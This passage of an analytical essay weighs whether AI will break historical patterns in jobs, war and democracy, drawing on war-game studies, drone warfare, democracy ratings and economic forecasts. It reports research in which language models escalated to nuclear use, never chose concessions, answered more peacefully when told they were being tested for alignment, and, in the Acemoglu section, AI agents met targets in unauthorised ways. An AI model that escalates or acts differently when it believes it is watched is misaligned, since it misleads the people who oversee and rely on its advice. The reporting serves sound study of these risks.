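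A recession could make the labour-market data harder to interpret. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, and that the bank expects the present market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year. The start of a break from historical precedent might therefore look like an ordinary recession. The planner could tell the two apart by checking whether the share of people in work was still falling three years after output had passed its old peak.

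Better data would shorten the wait for answers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would be frequent records of every worker's age, occupation and employment. American researchers must now choose between payroll records that cover only some firms and surveys too small to follow young people in particular occupations. A government that combined its tax records with occupation codes could check within a year or two whether the young people missing from large firms are working somewhere else.

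## War games, battlefield use and political data

Economists who study AI and jobs have payroll records for millions of people. Nobody has comparable data on AI and great-power war, because serious crises are rare and governments keep their deliberations secret. Researchers have instead used language models to play the leaders of imaginary countries. Real combat provides evidence on the narrower question of whether machines can replace soldiers. The evidence on democracy comes from yearly ratings of countries and a few studies of elections and surveillance.

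### Crises played by language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early experiment in which one language model played all eight countries in each 14-turn simulation. Every turn, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios: a peaceful start, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

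All five models escalated early, even when the scenario began peacefully, and none de-escalated significantly later. They also built up their armed forces when they could have disarmed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions. The fifth model, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, did so in about 7% of its actions, and its recorded reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later team got similar results from 12 newer models.

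Rivera's experiment had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have been calmer than the models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. In that study, 48 teams totaling 214 national-security experts played through a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Each team first decided when American forces could fire, then chose a response after an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models played the same game by simulating whole teams.

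GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models behaved less like the experts. Some of the differences were towards restraint, as all three models were more likely than people to order their forces to hold fire unless fired upon. But GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when the researchers gave it the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation.

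Lamparth and colleagues also told the models that everyone on a team was a strict pacifist, or that everyone was an aggressive sociopath, but this made no significant difference to what the teams did. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. In 1965 George Ball and Dean Rusk drew opposite lessons from the wars each knew best, and a model simulating their debate might have left out Ball's dissent.

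Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They did not have to do what they had announced.

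In 95% of the war games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other backed down only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons and lost every game against another model. When a deadline made defeat look certain, it used them in every game and won 75% of the time.

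### Why the rates differ so much

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much lower figures in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to respond to 151 scenarios by choosing from a short list of options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23% of answers, depending on the model, and chose to use them in under 2%.

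Part of the gap arises because Payne counted games, while Jensen counted single answers. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of the games would include nuclear use at least once.

Payne's rules probably explain much of the rest. The side that escalated further gained territory, and enough territory won the game. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the players could not strike a bargain like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Another rule, meant to represent accidents, randomly replaced some moves with more violent ones and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a LessWrong post, objects that Payne's totals count these accidents as if the models had chosen them. The objection to the totals is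 fair, although Payne's text does say which wars were accidental.

The language of the prompt can also affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models play a game in which they could destroy an enemy that could not retaliate. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was going to win without launching, it still launched in 40% of the runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language.

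| Study | What the models played | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Eight countries over 14 turns | 0 to 0.2% of actions, or 7% without safety training |
| Payne | Two rivals over about 16 turns | 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | One multiple-choice answer | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | One move against a defenceless enemy | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on model, scenario and language |

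A government that tests a model before using it may also see more restraint in testing than in later use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average answer was 21, but it fell to 7 when he added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values.

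### What a game without stakes can show

Neither models nor human players lose anything by launching missiles in a war game, but human players bring the fears and habits of their careers and can explain their choices afterwards. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide evidence about models but little evidence about how people would behave in a crisis.

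Panda and Reddie also suggest that models escalate because they learn from published writing on strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials usually express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, though nobody has tested it by training a model on different material. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report on a war game for NATO defence attachés, describes a related weakness. The AI that played the adversary behaved so rationally that it could leave out a leader's psychology and domestic politics.

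Payne's 95% is therefore no reason to raise an estimate of the chance of war between the United States and China. The games are better evidence about the advice a leader would get from a model. Within one experiment, every model faces the same rules, so the rules can't explain why one model is more violent than another. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time on only 43% of the crisis prompts. An official who asked once would not know that asking again might have produced the opposite recommendation.

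Leaders have kept the long peace partly by hesitating and listening to advisers who disagreed. A model that never suggests a concession could narrow a president's options even if the president makes the final decision. Jensen and colleagues did not test how a model's advice affects the people who receive it, and list the question as a subject for future research.

### Drones and soldiers

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of whether machines can replace soldiers. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian lawmaker and officer, estimated in 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. Most of these drones had a human pilot, but software was taking over the last part of the flight, when jamming often cuts the pilot's connection. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated the same year that the software raised the share of drones that hit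 their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

Both countries still needed huge numbers of people. Ukraine's armed forces grew from roughly 250,000 before the 2022 invasion to about 880,000 by January 2025, and in 2024 the government lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. Russia called up 300,000 men in September 2022, and hundreds of thousands of others left the country. For at least the next three years, the Kremlin avoided another mass call-up and relied mainly on volunteers. Although Russia was a dictatorship with plenty of drones, it attracted recruits with payments that often exceeded a year's average wage.

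Drones need crews, mechanics and factories, and infantry still have to hold ground. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv using only ground robots and aerial drones, but such attacks were unusual enough to make the news. Ukraine had nearly 3% of the people in its territory in uniform, more than great powers have usually mobilised since 1970. Because Ukraine is a smaller country fighting for its survival, its mobilisation rate is weak evidence of how many soldiers a great power would need in a war far from home.

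AI helped Israel choose targets faster in Gaza. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts checked every target. Israel still called up about 300,000 reservists at the start of the war, so faster targeting had not removed its need for soldiers.

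#### Whether fewer casualties make war easier to choose

If drones eventually replace soldiers, leaders may find it easier to start wars. The political scientist John Mueller found in 1973 that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties grew tenfold. Between 2004 and 2018 the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with. Sending troops on that many raids would have led to American deaths and probably reduced public support.

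But losing a machine also gives leaders less reason to retaliate. In 2022 the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reported on war games in which military officers responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of an aircraft with a crew. Consistent with this finding, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate.

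Drones may therefore make small attacks more common and easier to contain. Neither effect is strong evidence about war between the United States and China, where leaders have mainly feared losing cities. Drones don't reduce that danger unless AI also undermines second-strike capability.

### What the United States and China said in November 2026

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026. On 20 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Bessent called the agreement a major achievement of the trip.

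Voice of America reported that Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China said in its account only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

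The two governments have not said which actions count as major or how much a person must do to be involved. An officer who approves a target in 20 seconds is involved in some sense, and so is a president who picks from three options that a model drafted. Neither country could easily check whether the other was complying, because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't show whether a person or a machine gave an order.

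President Biden and Xi had reached a narrower and clearer agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House published this in its account of their meeting. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have now made some such commitment. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more than nuclear weapons, but a future leader could abandon it without breaking any written promise.

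### Democracy in the 2026 ratings

*Democracy Report 2026* (2026) is the latest yearly survey from the V-Dem Institute, the Gothenburg project that classed Hungary and Turkey as autocracies. According to the University of Technology Sydney's *New study shows global democracy hasn't been this bad since 1978* (2026), about 4,200 scholars and other experts rate countries on more than 600 attributes, such as press freedom. V-Dem defines *liberal democracies* as countries that combine free elections with strong courts, legislatures and civil rights.

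| Type of government, end of 2025 | Countries | People |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 31 | 0.6 billion |
| Electoral democracy | 56 | 1.6 billion |
| Electoral autocracy | 57 | 3.8 billion |
| Closed autocracy | 35 | 2.3 billion |

These figures come from the analysis site Re: Russia, except the number of liberal democracies, which is derived from V-Dem's total of 87 democracies. For the average person, democracy is back at its 1978 level. Weighting by population makes the decline of democracy look steeper, as it does the decline of war. V-Dem counts India as an autocracy. If it counted India as a democracy, the share of people living in autocracies would be about 56% instead of 74%. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little sign of a global decline, and that experts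 may have become more pessimistic.

The United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than 50 years, according to beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*. Italy and the United Kingdom are also among the ten countries newly sliding towards autocracy, according to the V-Dem Institute. All three are still democracies on V-Dem's scale, and all are richer than any democracy that has broken down. If one of them broke down, the record of rich democracies would be much less reassuring. Staffan Lindberg, who leads the V-Dem project, has observed that the present wave is slower and less violent than those of the twentieth century.

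AI is not the obvious cause of this decline. Lindberg blames the American administration for weakening checks and balances, politicising the civil service and intimidating judges, according to IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates*. A government can do all of these things without AI. Hungary's slide began after Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, twelve years before ChatGPT. It is also hard to attribute the American decline to citizens losing their economic value, because unemployment was close to 4% at the time.

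### AI in elections

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the American midterm elections of November 2026, up from about $60,000 in 2024, according to a Poynter count reported by Nieman Lab. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The $187 million was less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion in total political advertising that the tracker AdImpact had forecast for the 2026 elections.

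Some ads used AI only in place of stock footage, but one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue they never gave. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, Fortune reported. These figures show how much campaigns used AI, but not whether it changed any votes.

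Experiments suggest that conversations with chatbots persuade voters better than advertising. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. A chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of typical video ads in earlier elections. However, the participants had agreed to talk to the chatbot, and a campaign would first have to persuade voters to do so.

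### Surveillance and protest

Most of the direct evidence on AI and repression comes from China. In 2023 the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman reported that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after local political unrest. They also found that weather that normally brings people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had bought more of the technology. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of regions, because local governments don't control the weather.

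AI surveillance has not made protest impossible. In November 2022, people in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns despite some of the world's densest camera networks. The government dropped the lockdowns within weeks, though the virus was already spreading too fast to contain. Police later traced some of the protesters.

Nonviolent campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence have become less successful worldwide. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth calculated in 2020 that about 65% succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% after 2010. Chenoweth thought this was partly because governments had learned to respond more cleverly, but mainly because campaigns had become smaller and relied too much on street demonstrations. The decline began before police commonly used facial recognition, so AI can't have started it.

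### Whether states need their citizens less

Advertisements and cameras change how governments and citizens influence each other, but each still depends on the other. Dafoe worries that AI could end the state's dependence on its citizens, and there is very little direct data on that. The closest evidence may be the political scientist Xu Xu's 2021 study of Golden Shield, a digital surveillance programme that China introduced in the 2000s. Where it operated, county governments arrested more activists and spent less on public services, probably because officials who can identify their opponents have less need to keep everyone else content. But Golden Shield mostly predates modern AI, and those counties still depended on workers and police officers.

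Governments elsewhere also still depend on people who can refuse orders, and no government has yet put down a mass uprising with machines alone. In August 2024, Bangladesh's army decided not to fire on crowds defying a curfew, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country the next day.

In 2025, individual income taxes and payroll taxes brought in more than four-fifths of American federal revenue. If that share fell steadily and taxes on a few AI companies made up the difference, it would show, sooner than a crisis would, that the government was starting to depend less on its citizens' work.

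## The analogies and forecasts now used in AI strategy

Governments have to decide how tightly to regulate AI companies and how to help people who lose their jobs before tax receipts or casualty figures can show whether AI's effects are departing from historical patterns. Their advisers mostly argue from comparisons with earlier technologies and from surveys of what experts expect.

### Nuclear weapons

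People who worry about war or catastrophe usually compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Both technologies can do great good or great harm, both could endanger whole societies, and great powers compete over both. But AI has uses throughout the economy, it is hard to detect because it is software, private companies develop it, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is.

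Strategists use the nuclear comparison to support several policies. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed an international body like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Others want governments to control advanced chips as they control uranium. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which rival powers hold back from seeking dominance because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Deterrence is the part of the nuclear record that fits AI worst, because leaders know roughly what a missile would do to a city but can't be nearly as sure how close a rival is to a decisive lead in AI, or how long sabotage would delay it.

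Other lessons hold up better despite the differences. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan of 1946 for international control because it saw the plan as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, infer that rivals will see any AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage the same way. Toby Ord's argument depends on how ideas leak, which has little to do with what a bomb does. He noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, despite its security. He concluded that an AI project with equally good security would have rivals close behind it, so its leaders should not leave safety work until the last moment.

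Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology can be useful despite their differences, because the comparison supplies concepts, warnings and examples of bold proposals that governments once took seriously. She is right that a planner can borrow an idea from 1946 without predicting that AI will follow the nuclear record, but a planner cannot get the probability of war from any of these uses. Her review also included only works that recommend something for AI, so it largely leaves out authors who think the comparison is useless.

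In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology with three others that people had proposed as models for governing AI. He thought the right model would depend on what AI turned out to be like.

| Past technology | How people governed it | Kind of AI it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Inspections, treaties and controls on materials | Very dangerous, expensive to build, and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor |
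| Internet | Mostly voluntary technical standards | Low risk |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974, then agreed safety rules | Dangerous but widely accessible |
| Encryption | The United States restricted exports, but the software spread anyway | Vermeer advises caution about using this model at all |

A single AI system can move from one row to another. Training it may require a vast data centre that inspectors could find, but once the developer publishes the finished model, anyone can copy the file, much as people copied encryption software in the 1990s. Vermeer stresses that physical assets are far easier to govern than information. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them. The number has stayed low in large part because uranium is hard to enrich.

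### Steam engines and electricity

Economists more often compare AI with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution and with electricity. Ben Garfinkel, in a chapter for the same Oxford handbook as Dafoe's, distinguished two versions of this comparison. AI could be another general purpose technology, like electricity, or it could be one of the much rarer changes, like the shifts to farming and then to industry, that altered how fast whole economies could grow.

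Someone who expects "another Industrial Revolution" could mean that AI will spread as slowly as steam power did, or that economic growth will speed up as much as it did then. Robin Hanson estimated that the world economy doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and about every 15 years in the industrial era, so the second meaning implies a sixtyfold speedup.

The first version supports patience. A feature in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2025) compared AI with steam, electricity and computing and concluded that its full economic effect would take time. In *The "AI Job Apocalypse" Is a Complete Fantasy*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has money in AI companies, goes further and calls the fear of mass job loss a case of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken assumption that there is a fixed amount of work to do.

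Economists reject the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, but that doesn't show that people will get the additional work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen citing the tractor as a machine that removed unskilled jobs while growth created others. Demand for ploughing was not fixed either, but tractors still replaced horses, so the comparison supports Andreessen's conclusion only if people keep an advantage over AI that horses did not keep over engines.

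### Globalisation

In *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again* (September 2026), Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US trade representative, compares the quarrel over AI to the one over free trade. In both, he writes, people fear for their jobs, think a few firms and investors take most of the gains, feel that distant strangers or machines control their lives, and hear that nothing can stop the change.

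AI resembles trade most closely in how its gains and losses are distributed. Trade made goods cheaper for everyone, but few shoppers credited globalisation, while towns that lost factories knew the cause. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that competition from Chinese imports had eliminated 2 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011. The country as a whole continued to absorb labour, but many of the worst-hit places did not and had still not recovered a decade later.

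The analogy between AI and import competition is weaker on jobs. Imports mostly displaced factory workers, whose children could still become accountants, but AI competes for accountants' work too. Froman notes that some of AI's promoters don't promise new jobs, only an abundance that makes work unnecessary, and he doubts that most people want a life of basic income and video games.

He draws the political lesson that voters will not accept even large overall gains if they think only a handful of people are getting them. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found in 2024 that an American wage insurance scheme, which topped up the pay of workers displaced by trade if they took a lower-paid job, raised their earnings by more than $18,000 in total and paid for itself. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, recommends piloting wage insurance because it would help under very different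 forecasts about AI.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an influential case for relying on precedent. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean small. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) added in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it does not mean mundane or predictable either. They reject the view of AI as something like a separate species, and expect its effects to arrive as fast as people and organisations change.

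Events since then have changed the emphasis more than the thesis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI may well speed up drug discovery, for example, but new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. They criticise people who point to such delays and stop there, and want to know how testing could become faster. They also gave leading AI agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

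The gap between the code that programmers write with AI and the software they release shows that these delays are real. But the delays consist largely of work that people do, such as running trials, approving budgets and rewriting procedures. If AI learns to do that work too, the delays should shrink, which is why Kapoor and colleagues take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously enough to measure it. Their argument also applies better to jobs than to war. Slow adoption gives workers time to adjust, but fear of a disarming strike can spread faster than the means to carry one out.

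Daron Acemoglu makes a similar forecast about jobs but worries more about where AI is heading. In a July 2026 essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, he expected that within ten years AI would be able to take over less than 5% of work completely. His precedent is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which transcribed speech with 95% accuracy in 1997 but brought consumers little benefit for about two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor marketing choices and incompatible software. This is a good example of delay, but a single program that only took dictation is a weak guide to systems that write, code and answer customers. Acemoglu does not think the past guarantees a good result. He wants governments to tax labour and capital equally and to subsidise AI that helps workers, such as a tool that warns teachers which pupils are about to struggle.

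### Comparisons that console

In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, the historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the habit of drawing historical analogies for AI. He observes that the popular comparisons tend to have bearable endings. For example, the Allies defeated fascism, and the superpowers managed the nuclear arms race. These comparisons tacitly reassure anxious people that things will work out, and lead them to underestimate how new the situation may be.

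Tooze's main example is the Manhattan Project. Its scientists worked for a government at war, whereas "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering" drive the AI race. He repeats a colleague's remark that cancelling the bomb would not have crashed the stock market, while halting the AI boom might. This difference in causes matters because governments find it harder to stop something that pensions and share prices depend on.

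Tooze overstates how comforting strategists' analogies are. Some of the best-known ones end badly, including the horses, the oil states and the summer of 1914, and the nuclear specialists in Hatz's review dwell on the failure of 1946. Tooze also uses history himself when he compares AI with the Manhattan Project to find out what is new about it. His complaint applies best to people who remember the outcome of a historical episode but not its causes.

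### Three economists and one record

In June 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* published *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, a debate between Autor, Korinek and Gimbel, according to MIT. All three know the historical record well.

Autor expects the historical precedent to hold. MIT News quotes him as saying in the debate that technology automates, complements and "creates new expertise and new work". He did not expect human judgement, empathy and know-how to lose all economic value. Data from his research on new work support this view, though the findings for the years since 1980 were less reassuring.

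Korinek thinks the evidence that technology creates jobs comes from a temporary period in which labour was scarce. In a talk summarised in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he argued that for most of history land was scarce and workers were easy to replace. Industrialisation reversed this by making machines plentiful and workers scarce, which raised wages. If AI can reproduce labour, workers will stop being scarce again.

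Gimbel's Yale study found little sign of disruption so far, which is compatible with both Korinek's and Autor's forecasts. Wages in Korinek's model collapse only late in the process, and Autor can point out that forecasters have often predicted such a collapse and it hasn't happened. For an earlier test, they would have to disagree about something observable sooner, such as whether people or AI systems are filling the newest occupations.

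### What forecasters expect for growth and jobs

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed survey on these questions, run between October 2025 and February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments like Tetlock's).

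The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Participants estimated each scenario's probability, then forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario.

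| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Yearly growth, 2045–49 | The same, if progress is rapid | Adults in the labour force, 2050 | The same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

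The chances are averages and the other figures are medians. The labour force counts people looking for work, and in January 2025 it included 62.6% of American adults.

Most people who expect fast progress in AI do not expect economic growth to depart from past rates. Economists thought substantial progress more likely than not, yet they forecast growth close to the recent average of 2.4%. Even in the rapid-progress scenario, they expected slower growth than the United States had between 1951 and 1973.

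The economists were less optimistic about work. A participation rate of 55% would be lower than in any month since the official series began in 1948, although ageing would cause part of the fall. Karger and colleagues attribute about 4 of the 7 points to AI, or roughly 10 million jobs. The median economist's range for 2050 in the rapid scenario ran from 45.5% to 61%, which includes both a mild decline and a collapse. When the researchers pooled all the economists' forecasts, the chance of a rate below 45% in that scenario was about 14%. Economists gave the scenario itself a 14% chance, so the probability that both happen is about 2%. This figure is rough, because the economists who thought the rapid scenario more likely may also have expected lower participation in it.

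#### Why the forecasts differ

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) gives a common explanation for the disagreement between AI researchers and economists, that the researchers expect human-level AI and most economists do not. But Karger and colleagues found that their participants disagreed more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive.

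A weakness of that finding is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, while the long-range forecasts are for 2050. Two economists who both assume the rapid scenario may expect quite different progress from 2030 to 2050, and the method would count that disagreement as one about economics.

In their written explanations, the economists most often cited the decades it took electricity, cars and personal computers to raise productivity. Their forecasts therefore partly reflect how much they trust precedent, so planners can't treat them as independent evidence that precedent still holds.

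The team contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. The answers are also becoming dated. If the length of the tasks that leading models can complete has kept doubling every four months, it has grown about fivefold since the survey closed, and some participants would probably now give the slow scenario less weight.

Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, the equivalent date was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

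Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* reports that 75% of several hundred industry experts expected white-collar jobs to grow more slowly or to decline by 2030, a figure that combines a mild outcome with a severe one. The public is more pessimistic than the economists. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why the AI job apocalypse (probably) won't happen* (2026) cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year before, though only 30% worried about their own job.

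In July 2026, despite modest forecasts, hundreds of economists called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, as ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported. A person can think a collapse is unlikely and still want the government to prepare for one.

### Forecasts of war and democracy

Forecasts of war vary more, and most do not separate out the effect of AI. In late 2024 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, polled 357 strategists, and 40% of them expected a world war by 2035. This does not mean a 40% chance of war, because the Council did not ask how sure each strategist was. Braumoeller's rate of two systemic wars a century implies about an 18% chance of at least one in ten years.

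Also in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than ten million people. The median nuclear expert put the chance at 5% by 2045, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Superforecasters tend to start from base rates, while specialists know more ways for things to go wrong, and either of these could lead to a mistaken forecast here.

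An earlier tournament run by the institute did cover AI. In 2022 superforecasters gave a 2% chance that AI would cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and AI experts gave 12%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but hardly changed their estimates. Researchers can't yet score either group because the disagreements are mostly about the distant future.

Experts have expressed concern about democracy more often than they have given probabilities. More than half of the AI researchers in Grace's survey thought that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. Some of the economists also named political danger as a risk to growth. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2026 survey, reports that they mentioned war and social collapse among the extreme outcomes that rapid progress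 could bring. A median growth forecast does not show these possibilities because it describes the middle of the range.

### Whether to slow down

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the leading AI companies to pace development of their most advanced models. Froman wrote that no AI news had dominated the headlines as much since ChatGPT. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend).

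People's views on slowing AI development depend heavily on how much they trust precedent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide valuable time. But if institutions set the pace of AI's effects, governments have more to gain from strengthening hospitals, courts and cyber defences than from holding models back. Kapoor and colleagues also complain that many of the AI industry's critics share its assumption that capabilities alone determine what happens.

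Someone who expects historical patterns to break soon has a better reason to slow AI development, because displaced workers and rival governments cope better with gradual change than sudden change.

The survey figures show that the case for delay depends heavily on what counts as the failure of an old pattern. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay loses one unit of benefits but prevents ten units of harm if an old pattern is about to fail. Delay is then worthwhile when the chance of failure exceeds 10%. If the economists' rapid scenario counts as a failure, the chance is 14% and a planner should delay. If only a collapse in participation counts, the chance is about 2% and she should not, unless the risks of war and dictatorship bring the total above 10%.

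Acemoglu and the economist Joshua Gans debated restrictions on AI use in October 2026 (Gans 2026, *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*). Acemoglu blames recent incidents of AI agents breaking rules on what he calls distorted intelligence, which arises when developers train agents to meet targets they can't fully specify and the agents meet them in unauthorised ways. He would confine AI to safe uses, as laboratories confine dangerous microbes. Gans replies that such restrictions would have kept AI from nearly everyone who now uses it and left experiments to a few. He is optimistic that people can learn to manage AI's distortions because they have learned to manage one another's.

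That last step is a doubtful argument from precedent. Societies manage untrustworthy people with reputations, contracts and prisons, and a dishonest clerk, unlike an AI system, can't run as thousands of copies at once. Acemoglu's restrictions also have a drawback, because users discover both the benefits and many of the faults of a technology by trying it.

Precedent is more discouraging about whether a slowdown would hold. The 1974 pause in genetic engineering worked among a fairly small community of scientists who depended largely on public grants and had little money to lose. AI companies have investors to repay, and the American and Chinese governments each fear falling behind. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, also estimated in December 2026 that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.
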